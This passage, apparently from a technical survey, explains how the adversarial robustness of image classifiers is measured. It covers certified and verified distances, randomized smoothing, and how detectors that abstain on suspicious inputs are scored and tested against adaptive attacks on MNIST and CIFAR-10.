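| OrthConv network | 98.1% | 61.0% | 75.5% |
| LocLip network | 96.3% | 55.8% | 78.2% |
| BCP network | 92.4% | 47.9% | 64.7% |
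| CAP network | 88.1% | 44.5% | 67.9% |

The new prototype model has the highest certified score, but it may not be the most robust. Its exact score of 73.0% is above the attack-based scores of BCP and CAP, so it is more robust than those two at this threshold. We can't tell whether it is more robust than GloRob, OrthConv and LocLip, because their true scores could be above or below 73.0%.

Exact distances also provide a check on older attacks. At a threshold of 1.5, the exact score of the nearest-neighbour classifier is 52.1%. Such a classifier scored 53% under the attacks in the 2018 digit comparison, so those attacks missed very little. At the same threshold, the new prototype model has an exact score of 75.5%. ABS, the digit model with one image generator per class, scored 80% under attack in 2018, but its exact score is unknown and may be lower.

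For a classifier that measures L2 distance, the same approach gives exact L1 and L∞ distances and therefore an exact union accuracy. With limits of 1 for L1, 0.3 for L2 and 0.1 for L∞, the new model's union accuracy is 85.8%. This equals its L∞ score, so adding the L1 and L2 limits does not lower it further.

### The bound for the ABS digit model

The reasoning for prototypes nearly carries over to ABS, whose generators produce a range of images for each digit. A small L2 change can shift the distances to these images only slightly, which limits how fast the ten scores can change. For each test image, Schott and colleagues calculated an L2 distance within which the order of the scores cannot change. The mean of these distances is 0.690 for ABS and 0.601 for Binary ABS. The median distances under attack were 2.3 for ABS and 1.3 for Binary ABS.

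For ABS, 0.690 is the mean lower bound and 2.3 is the median attack distance, so they are not lower and upper limits on the same quantity. A mean can be far from a median. For example, lower bounds of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.9 have a mean of 0.7 and a median of 0.2. Schott and colleagues reported the mean so that readers could compare it with that of an earlier certified network, which was 0.48. The mean attack distance would have been a better comparison for the mean lower bound, but a single failed attack makes it infinite.

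The mean lower bound limits the certified score. If more than 46% of the images had lower bounds above 1.5, the mean would exceed 0.690, so at most 46% are certified at 1.5, compared with the 80% that survived the attacks.

The bound is also not fully proven, because it depends on the distance from the input to the closest image that each generator can produce, and the model finds that image by searching. If the search misses it, the calculated radius is too large. Schott and colleagues consider the estimate tight, because the search covers only a few dimensions and starts from thousands of random points. Repeating the search with other random seeds changed the mean by only about 0.005.

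### From a network's features back to pixels

Prototypes made of raw pixels classify photographs poorly. GLVQ, for example, has a clean accuracy of 40.7% on CIFAR-10. Networks that end in a prototype layer, such as those of Khan and colleagues, are more accurate, but their margin certifies a radius in the space of the network's output features, not in pixels.

Voráček and Hein tried this with the features behind LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. Their CIFAR-10 classifier has a clean accuracy of 80.3% and a certified score of 40.5% at an LPIPS radius where attacks reduced an earlier adversarially trained network's accuracy to 9.8%. Their classifier is therefore provably more robust by that measure. However, L∞ attacks reduce its accuracy to 2% at 4/255 and to zero at 8/255.

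A radius of ε among features guarantees a radius of ε/L in pixels, where L, the Lipschitz constant, is the most by which the network φ can multiply a distance. Khalid and Paaßen (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, prove this in one line. For any image y with ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε/L,

$$\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(y)\| \;\le\; L \cdot \|x-y\| \;\le\; L \cdot \frac{\varepsilon}{L} = \varepsilon .$$

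For instance, with a radius of 3 among features and L = 2, every pixel change up to 1.5 is safe. Khalid and Paaßen call the theorem "somewhat trivial". Proving a small L for a real network is the hard part, and they did not do it. Like Khan and colleagues, they only penalised the network during training when it moved an image and its noisy copy too far apart.

Random noise is a poor test of the worst case. Suppose a network has a single output w·x, where x has 784 pixels and w has an L2 length of 5. Its Lipschitz constant is 5, because a change in the direction of w, which an attacker would choose, alters the output by five times the size of the change. A change in a random direction alters the output by only about 5/√784 ≈ 0.18 times its size, so the penalty would almost never apply.

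The experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ten classes from ImageNet, and the only attack was the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack from the panda example. The networks with both prototypes and the penalty did best. But this attack is weak, as the 2018 results for the Madry model showed, so the scores are uncertified upper limits that a stronger attack might lower a great deal.

Multiplying together each layer's largest stretching factor gives a proven L. This product is often much too large, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. A larger L means a smaller certified radius. The CLEVER method instead estimates L by sampling gradients around an image and extrapolating to the largest one. Its radius is not guaranteed, because it is too large if the samples miss the steepest direction. Siedel and colleagues used CLEVER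 for a lower estimate of each distance and attacks for an upper one, and concluded that CLEVER fell short of their expectations.

### Distances from formal verification

Verifiers can certify networks that were not specially designed for certification. Given a network, an image and a perturbation size ε, a complete verifier with enough time and memory either finds an adversarial example within ε or proves that there is none. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) turned these yes-or-no answers into distances with a form of binary search. For MNIST they used L∞ sizes from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, so a search without failures brackets the distance to within 0.002. They ran two queries at once because one answer can make the other query unnecessary. For example, a proof for 0.05 also covers 0.03.

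The first experiment used twelve fully connected MNIST networks with ordinary training, along with 100 training images and 100 test images. This gave 2,301 pairs of a network and an image it classified correctly. For only 2.6% of these pairs, a query ran out of time or memory and left a wider bracket. The mean lower bounds on the test images ranged from 0.027 to 0.068, far below the usual MNIST limit of 0.3.

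Rankings depend on the threshold here too. On the training images, a network called "net" scored 100% at a threshold of 0.012 and one called "relu_4_1024" scored 93%. At 0.04, net scored 49% and relu_4_1024 scored 66%. Bosman and colleagues leave out images that a network misclassified before any change. Counting those as failures lowers relu_4_1024's scores to roughly 86% and 61% and hardly affects net's, so the ranking still reverses. Since these are verified distances, a weak attack cannot have caused the reversal.

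For eleven of the twelve networks, the distances were compatible with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the distances follow a bell curve. If this held generally, a small sample of images would be enough to estimate the whole robustness curve. But the statistical test used about 100 images per network, so it could have missed moderate departures from a log-normal distribution. Most of the adversarially trained networks that the researchers examined later did not fit one.

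The 2,301 distances took 8,132 hours of processor time, about three and a half hours each. A single processor core would have needed eleven months. Larger and more robust networks often exceeded the limit of one hour per query:

| Network | Training | Searches with a failed query between the bounds | Images with no answer at all | Average gap between the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | Ordinary | 19% | 0% | 0.003 |
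| MNIST, fully connected | Adversarial | 31% | 0% | 0.003 |
| MNIST, convolutional | Ordinary | 78% | 0% | 0.016 |
| MNIST, convolutional | Adversarial | 100% | 0% | 0.036 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Ordinary | 39% | 22% | 0.007 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Adversarial | 51% | 47% | 0.046 |

For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the verifier returned no result on nearly half the images. On the rest, the average gap of 0.046 is larger than the usual threshold of 8/255, or 0.031. Verification therefore provides little information about this network's score at that threshold. These networks are also small by current standards.

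Training can make verification easier. Interval bound propagation starts with the range each pixel can take within the attack limit and calculates the resulting range of each unit's output, layer by layer. If the lowest possible logit of the correct class is above the highest possible logit of every other class, no change within the limit can fool the network. Training then favors narrow ranges. Saralajew and colleagues cite 2019 results for such networks. On MNIST at an L∞ limit of 0.3, the verified score was 92.0% and the score under attack was 93.9%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the two scores were 32.0% and 34.8%, but clean accuracy was only 49.5%.

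### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify much larger networks because it uses only their answers. It classifies many copies of an image, each with different Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most common answer. If the network gives the correct class for a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half, no L2 change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this radius is 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. Since p is estimated from a sample, the certificate holds only with high probability, and one image can take about 100,000 passes through the network. Voráček and Hein list two smoothed MNIST networks from 2021. With σ = 0.5, clean accuracy was 98.7%, and the certified score was 81.8% at a radius of 1.5 and zero at 2. With σ = 1, clean accuracy fell to 93.7%, but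 the certified scores at the same radii were 62.7% and 44.9%. The zero is probably due to the sample size, because even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same answer, the radius that can be certified with 99.9% confidence is only about 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, a smoothed network from 2019 had a certified score of about 73% at a radius of 36/255, compared with 44.0% for GTLVQ's certificate.

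## Classifiers that reject suspicious inputs

Some classifiers can abstain, which means refusing to name a class. An attack on one of these classifiers succeeds only if the classifier accepts the altered image and misclassifies it. The evaluator also has to decide how much to penalize a refusal.

### Counting refusals

The rule now in common use comes from Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. A sample passes if the system accepts the unaltered image and labels it correctly, and then either refuses or correctly labels every version altered by at most t. The formula for threshold accuracy stays the same, and only the distance changes:

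$$e(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the system refuses or mislabels } x, \\ \min \{ \|\delta\| : x+\delta \text{ is accepted and mislabelled} \} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The score is the share of samples with e(x) > t. The first line matters because a system that refuses everything never makes an accepted mistake. Suppose a detector gives these results on 100 images:

| Result | Images |
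|---|---|
| Accepted and wrong before any change | 4 |
| Refused before any change | 10 |
| Right at first, but some change within t gives an accepted mistake | 20 |
| Right at first, and changes within t lead at worst to a refusal | 30 |
| Right under every change within t | 36 |

If only accepted mistakes count as failures, the detector scores 76%, assuming that no change turns one of the ten refused images into an accepted mistake. Under the same rule, a system that refuses everything scores 100%. Under Tramèr's rule, the detector scores 66% and the system that refuses everything scores 0%. Counting every refusal as an error gives ordinary threshold accuracy, which is 36% for the detector.

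Another approach is to report both the error rate among accepted inputs and the share of inputs accepted. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) studies a strict version in which an adversary chooses a sequence of inputs and the learner must either classify each one correctly or abstain. The aim is to prove a limit on how often the learner abstains.

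How to treat refusals can also depend on the experiment. *Robust Privacy* (2026), which uses randomized smoothing to protect private data, reports refusals when it measures certified distances, because an input that fails certification has no certified distance. When it tests attacks that try to extract information from the model, it makes the model answer every time. Otherwise, an attack that failed only because the model refused to answer could be counted as a success for the defence.

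### Attacking the input a second time

An attack that searches for the smallest successful change stops just past the decision boundary, so the altered image is unusually close to it. In the earlier four-pixel example, the original image was 0.18 from the boundary in L2. An attack that moves it by 0.181 leaves it 0.001 past the boundary, so a second attack needs a change of only about 0.001 to reverse the answer.

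Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, turned this into a detector, building on an idea that Worzyk and Kramer tested in 2018. The detector runs the Carlini and Wagner attack on each image, measures the change needed to alter its classification, and flags the image if that change is below a limit set for the norm used to measure it.

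They also proved a result for L2. Suppose the first attack converges to a point on the boundary and stops within a distance r of it. Under certain conditions, including a small enough step size, the second attack never goes further than 3r from that point. The longer the first attack runs, the smaller r becomes, while the distances of unaltered images stay the same, so in the limit the detector perfectly separates attacked images from unaltered ones.

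The separation on CIFAR-10 was good but not perfect. The researchers used 5,000 original and 5,000 attacked images for L0 and L2, and 1,000 of each for L∞. They chose limits that favoured catching attacks over avoiding false alarms.

| Norm | Limit | Attacked images flagged | Originals flagged | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 5.01 | 94.5% | 15.2% | 89.6% |
| L2 | 0.0089 | 96.3% | 4.2% | 96.1% |
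| L∞ | 0.032 | 98.4% | 16.3% | 91.1% |

Detection accuracy is the share of images that the detector sorts correctly into attacked and original, not the share that the network classifies correctly. The L2 row contains 208 false alarms, which agrees with the published accuracy, although the paper's text mentions only 16.

The second attack also restored the network's original classification for 4,997 of the 5,000 images attacked under L2. It did so only 73% of the time when the first attack had targeted a particular wrong class.

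None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knows about it can push inputs further past the boundary, and the Carlini and Wagner attack already has a setting for this. Rottmann and colleagues left testing against such an attacker to future work and did not claim that their detector would withstand one.

### How much further the attacker has to go

For L1, L2 and L∞, a short argument gives the extra distance. Suppose a system measures distances exactly and refuses every input that a change of size s or less would move to a different class. Let x be an image that the underlying classifier gets right, with adversarial distance d, and let x′ be an altered version that the system accepts and mislabels. Since the system accepted x′, every point within s of x′ has the same wrong label. The original x has the right label, so it must be more than s away. Now move from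 x′ straight towards x by a distance of s. The point reached is still mislabelled, so it is at least d from x. Hence

$$\|x'-x\| \;\ge\; d + s .$$

An attacker can therefore still succeed by going further past the boundary, but this requires a change at least s larger. The system also refuses the unaltered image if d ≤ s. A sample is sure to pass if d > s and d + s > t. With s = t/2, both conditions become d > t/2, so the score with abstention at t equals the classifier's ordinary threshold accuracy at t/2.

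The ten worst-case distances in the earlier worked example were 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.5, 1.3, 2.1, 2.6, 3.5 and 4.0. If these are treated as exact, threshold accuracy at 1.5 is 40%. If the system refuses every input within 0.75 of a boundary, the score with abstention is 80%. But accuracy on unaltered images falls from 90% to 80%, because the system refuses the image with a distance of 0.4.

In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) analysed the same rule and proved that no attack that changes an image by s or less can succeed. For larger changes, the attacker needs an altered image that is mislabelled along with every image within s of it. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, finding such an image is harder in the worst case than running the detector. Marro and Lombardi expect finding one to be easy in practice when the attacker's limit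 is much larger than s.

Exact distances take too long to compute for large networks, so a practical detector has to rely on estimates from ordinary attacks. Because these estimates can be too large, the detector may accept an adversarial example. A detector that uses proven lower bounds never accepts an input whose distance is below the threshold, but it may reject inputs whose distance is above it.

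To see how good the estimates are, Marro and Lombardi ran seven simple attacks on about 2,200 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compared the smallest L∞ distances with those from an exact solver. The attacks overestimated the distance by 4.1% on average for MNIST and 2.2% for CIFAR-10. The errors were regular enough that a simple linear correction would remove most of them. However, the networks had at most about 80,000 parameters, and the test images were ordinary, whereas an attacker would look for unusual inputs on which the detector's attacks fail.

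### Attacks that aim past the boundary

In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) tested a detector of this kind against attackers who knew about it. Their system, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), starts with an adversarially trained network. It runs projected gradient descent on each input within a small L∞ radius and refuses the input if the predicted class changes. They chose the radius so that the system would refuse about 1% of correctly classified, unaltered images on MNIST and about 5% on CIFAR-10. This gave a radius of 0.1 for MNIST and 0.0055 (about 1.4/255) for CIFAR-10.

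The researchers' strongest attack on the accepted answers searches for an image that the network misclassifies with high confidence both before and after the detector's own search. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this attack lowered the score with abstention to 57.4%, from 60.7% under AutoAttack, which does not take the detector into account. On house numbers (SVHN), the score fell from 64.2% to 56.7%.

With all attacks combined, the CIFAR-10 score was 56.7% at 8/255 and 17.1% at 16/255. The detector's radius is less than a fifth of 8/255, so it could not have added much protection at 16/255. On MNIST, the radius is 0.1, a third of the training limit of 0.3, and the system scored 96.1% at 0.3 and 90.4% at 0.4. A similar network that refused inputs only when its confidence was low scored 0% at 0.4. This fits the argument above, since if a network resists changes up to 0.3 and refuses everything within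 0.1 of a boundary, an attacker should need a change larger than 0.4 to get a wrong answer accepted.

### Abstaining without a certificate

A system can also abstain whenever it cannot certify its answer. Suppose it answers only if the certified radius is greater than t. It then answers an unaltered image correctly exactly when the network is right and the certified radius is greater than t. A sample counts toward certified threshold accuracy under the same two conditions, so that accuracy equals the share of unaltered images the system answers correctly.

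The rule also protects images that the system would refuse even unaltered. If the system accepts an image altered by at most t, the certified region around the altered image includes the original, so both get the same answer. An attacker limited to t can cause refusals but cannot turn a correct answer into an accepted mistake.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, built this rule into a network called a GloRo Net by adding an extra class for refusals. Let y_j be the highest logit, and let K_i be a proven limit on how much logit i can change per unit of L2 change in the image. The logit for refusing is

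$$y_{\bot} = \max_{i \neq j} \left[\, y_i + (K_i + K_j)\,\varepsilon \,\right] .$$

This assumes the worst case, where the leading class's logit falls as far as it can and a rival's rises as far as it can. If the logits are 5.0, 3.0 and 1.0 and every K is 2, then at ε = 0.3 the refusal logit is 3.0 + 1.2 = 4.2, which is below 5.0, so the network answers. At ε = 0.6 the refusal logit is 5.4, which is above 5.0, so the network abstains. Refusal is never the correct label in training, so training pushes the network towards answers it can certify.

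A system that abstained on every input would satisfy the robustness condition, as Leino and colleagues note, so the system also has to answer often enough to be useful. If the GloRo network in the earlier comparison of MNIST classifiers abstained whenever it could not certify an L2 distance of 1.58, it would answer only 62.8% of unaltered images correctly and abstain on most of the rest. However, certifying half that distance is enough to ensure that no two inputs within 1.58 of each other receive different answers.

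*An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) obtains guarantees from a simpler rule. The system compares the network's features for an input with those of the training examples. It answers with the class of the nearest example if that example is within a distance τ, and otherwise refuses to answer. An attacker then has to bring the features close to an example of another class, not just across a boundary. A smaller τ makes this harder but also makes the system refuse more ordinary inputs. According to *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021), there is a trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness regardless of the method used to choose where to abstain.

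A certificate is also only as reliable as the program that computes it. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* that earlier programs for globally robust networks could certify answers that were not robust, and that an attacker could exploit this. One cause is power iteration, a common method for estimating how much a layer can stretch a change. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates the stretch and makes the certified radius too large. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement certifier in Dafny, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof that the program is correct.

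### Two measures of confidence

Many detectors reject inputs on which the network has low confidence, but an attacker can often make a network confident in a wrong answer. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) therefore combines confidence with an estimate of the "true confidence", the probability the network gives to the correct class.

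When the network's confidence is above one half, its true confidence (the probability it gives the correct class) is above one half if its answer is right and below one half if its answer is wrong. This is because confidence and true confidence are equal for a right answer, while a wrong answer leaves less than one half of the probability for all the other classes, including the correct one.

True confidence depends on the correct label, which the system doesn't know. Pang and colleagues therefore train a small additional network, A(x), to estimate the ratio of true confidence to confidence, and define

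$$\text{rectified confidence} = \text{confidence} \times A(x) .$$

Suppose the confidence is 0.8. The correct ratio is 1 for a right answer and at most 0.25 for a wrong one. If A is never off by more than 0.1, the rectified confidence is at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for a right answer and at most 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28 for a wrong one. In general, if A is off by at most ξ/2, the separation holds for every input with confidence above 1/(2 − ξ). But nobody can check how far off A is on a new input. In one of the paper's experiments, only about half of the adversarial examples met the conditions.

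Pang and colleagues report the accuracy of accepted answers when the rule rejects at most 5% of correctly classified images. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network under projected gradient descent at 8/255, this accuracy was 58.2% with rectified confidence and 57.3% with ordinary confidence.

This measure divides by the number of accepted answers, so it can't be compared directly with the score defined above. It can also make a detector look more useful than it is. In a similar test, the network was right on 53.6% of attacked images, and refusing low-confidence answers raised accuracy on the rest to 57.2%. If the rule refused exactly 5% of the right answers, it must have refused only about 18% of the wrong ones.

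The researchers also attacked both the classifier and the rejector, using five different objectives, and rectified confidence still did better than ordinary confidence. In another test, they searched for the smallest change that would fool the network and also push the rectified confidence above its median on the training images. This required an L2 change of 3.28, compared with 0.87 for fooling the network alone. Part of the increase comes from using the median as the threshold, which is strict, since a rule that refuses only 5% of correct answers would accept much lower values.

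Chen and colleagues later tested the method with their own attacks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it scored 48.8% with abstention, while an adversarially trained network that used ordinary confidence scored 50.0%. At 16/255, the scores were 11.3% and 10.5%. The method's advantage over ordinary confidence therefore did not hold up on CIFAR-10 under these attacks.

### A robust detector yields a slow classifier

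Tramèr proved that, apart from computing time, detecting an adversarial example is easier than classifying it correctly only by a factor of two in the size of the change. If a detector has a given score with abstention at ε, one can use it to build a classifier that never abstains and has at least the same robust accuracy at ε/2.

The classifier first passes the input to the detector and returns the detector's answer if there is one. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's answer for that one. If no such input exists, the classifier guesses.

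To see why this works, suppose an original image x passes the detector's test at ε, and the attacker changes it by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the altered image, it labels it correctly. If it rejects the altered image, the search will succeed, because x is an accepted input within ε/2 of that image. The search may find a different accepted input, but that input is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector labels it correctly too. For the same reason, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

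The search is far too slow for a real network, but the result is useful for checking claims about detectors. Tramèr converted the published results of 14 detectors into scores with abstention and compared each with the best known classifier at half the distance. For 12 of the 14, the claim implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. Some examples are:

| Year of detector | Dataset | Norm and ε | Claimed score at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
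|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| 2021 | MNIST | L2, 8.9 | at least 74% | 0% |
| 2019 | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| 2018 | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| 2019 | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| 2017 | ImageNet | L∞, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

The 2021 MNIST claim is especially implausible because 8.9 is larger than the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of another class. Most of the 14 papers tested only attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, and later attacks broke several of the defences.

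Classifiers have improved since 2021, but not enough to make all of these claims plausible. The CIFAR-10 leader on RobustBench has 73.71% accuracy at 8/255, so its accuracy at 10/255 can be no higher. The 2018 claim of at least 81% at 20/255 still implies a classifier that is more accurate at 10/255 than the current leader.

The reduction does not prove that such a claim is false, because a slow classifier might be more robust than any fast one. Tramèr considers this unlikely. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, which suggests that classifiers need more data rather than more computing power, and the reduction adds no data. The slow classifier also uses its extra computation only when it classifies an input, not during training.

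Certified results closely match the factor of two. The best certified CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison scored 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector scored 37% at 8/255. At twice these distances, the classifier scored 33% and the detector 32%.

The reverse also holds, by the argument about refusing inputs near a boundary. A classifier with a given robust accuracy at ε/2 becomes a detector with the same score at ε if it refuses every input within ε/2 of a boundary. But its accuracy on unaltered images falls to the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2. For example, the RobustBench leader would score up to 73.71% with abstention at 16/255 but would refuse roughly a fifth of the unaltered images.

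### Making refusals of small changes cost more

Tramèr's rule penalizes refusing an unaltered image but not refusing one with a barely noticeable change, so a detector can raise its score by refusing slightly altered images. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), a method from 2020, trains a network to have low confidence on altered images so that the system can refuse them. Chen and colleagues found that on MNIST it refused only 1.82% of unaltered images and scored 75.5% with abstention at an L∞ limit of 0.4. But for 99.3% of the images, some change of at most 0.02 made the system refuse.

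Small changes also happen by accident, such as when dirt gets on a camera. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023) added random noise of 1/255 to CIFAR-10 images. CCAT rejected 78.6% of them, while an ordinary network classified 92.4% correctly. In a fast-moving car, a rejection can be dangerous because the driver may not be able to take over in time. Addepalli and colleagues argue that a system should classify weakly altered images and reject only those altered enough to make a mistake likely.

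Chen and colleagues put this idea into the score by making the cost of a refusal depend on the size r of the change. The cost is never higher for a larger change, and an accepted mistake always costs 1. They consider two kinds of cost:

$$\text{step: } \; 1 \text{ if } r \le \alpha t, \text{ otherwise } 0 \qquad\qquad \text{ramp: } \; \left(1 - \frac{r}{t}\right)^{k} .$$

For each sample, the attacker chooses the change within t that produces the highest cost. With the step cost, a sample passes if the system never refuses a version changed by αt or less and never gives a wrong label to a version changed by t or less. Setting α = 0 gives Tramèr's rule, and α = 1 gives ordinary threshold accuracy, which treats every refusal as an error. Chen and colleagues recommend plotting the score for every α, because users can then calculate the average cost for other cost functions from the plot.

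The ten distances from the worked example show the trade-off. Suppose again that t = 1.5 and the system refuses every input within 0.75 of a boundary. The smallest change that causes a refusal is then d − 0.75, so a sample passes only if d > 0.75 + 1.5α.

| Refusals count as errors up to a change of | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System that refuses near a boundary | 80% | 60% | 40% | 30% |
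| Same classifier, never refusing | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Refusing inputs helps if only refusals of slightly changed inputs are penalized, but hurts if every refusal counts as an error. When the penalty for refusing falls in a straight line as the change grows (k = 1), the average loss is 0.49 for the system that refuses and 0.60 for the one that doesn't.

On CIFAR-10, a step at just 5% of the limit, or 0.4/255, was enough to expose CCAT. The scores below are for L∞ changes of up to 8/255:

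| System | Only refusals of unaltered images count | Refusals up to 0.4/255 also count |
|---|---|---|
| CCAT | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, refusing at low confidence | 50.0% | 49.9% |
| Rectified confidence | 48.8% | 48.7% |
| CPR | 56.7% | 56.7% |

CPR does less well when rejecting inputs with large changes is also penalized. If every rejection of a change up to 8/255 counts as an error, its CIFAR-10 score falls to 44.4% or less. On MNIST with changes up to 0.3, a ramp cost and k = 2, its average cost was 0.133, compared with 0.097 for an adversarially trained network that rejected inputs at low confidence. MNIST digits are often still easy to classify after large changes, and CPR tends to reject them.
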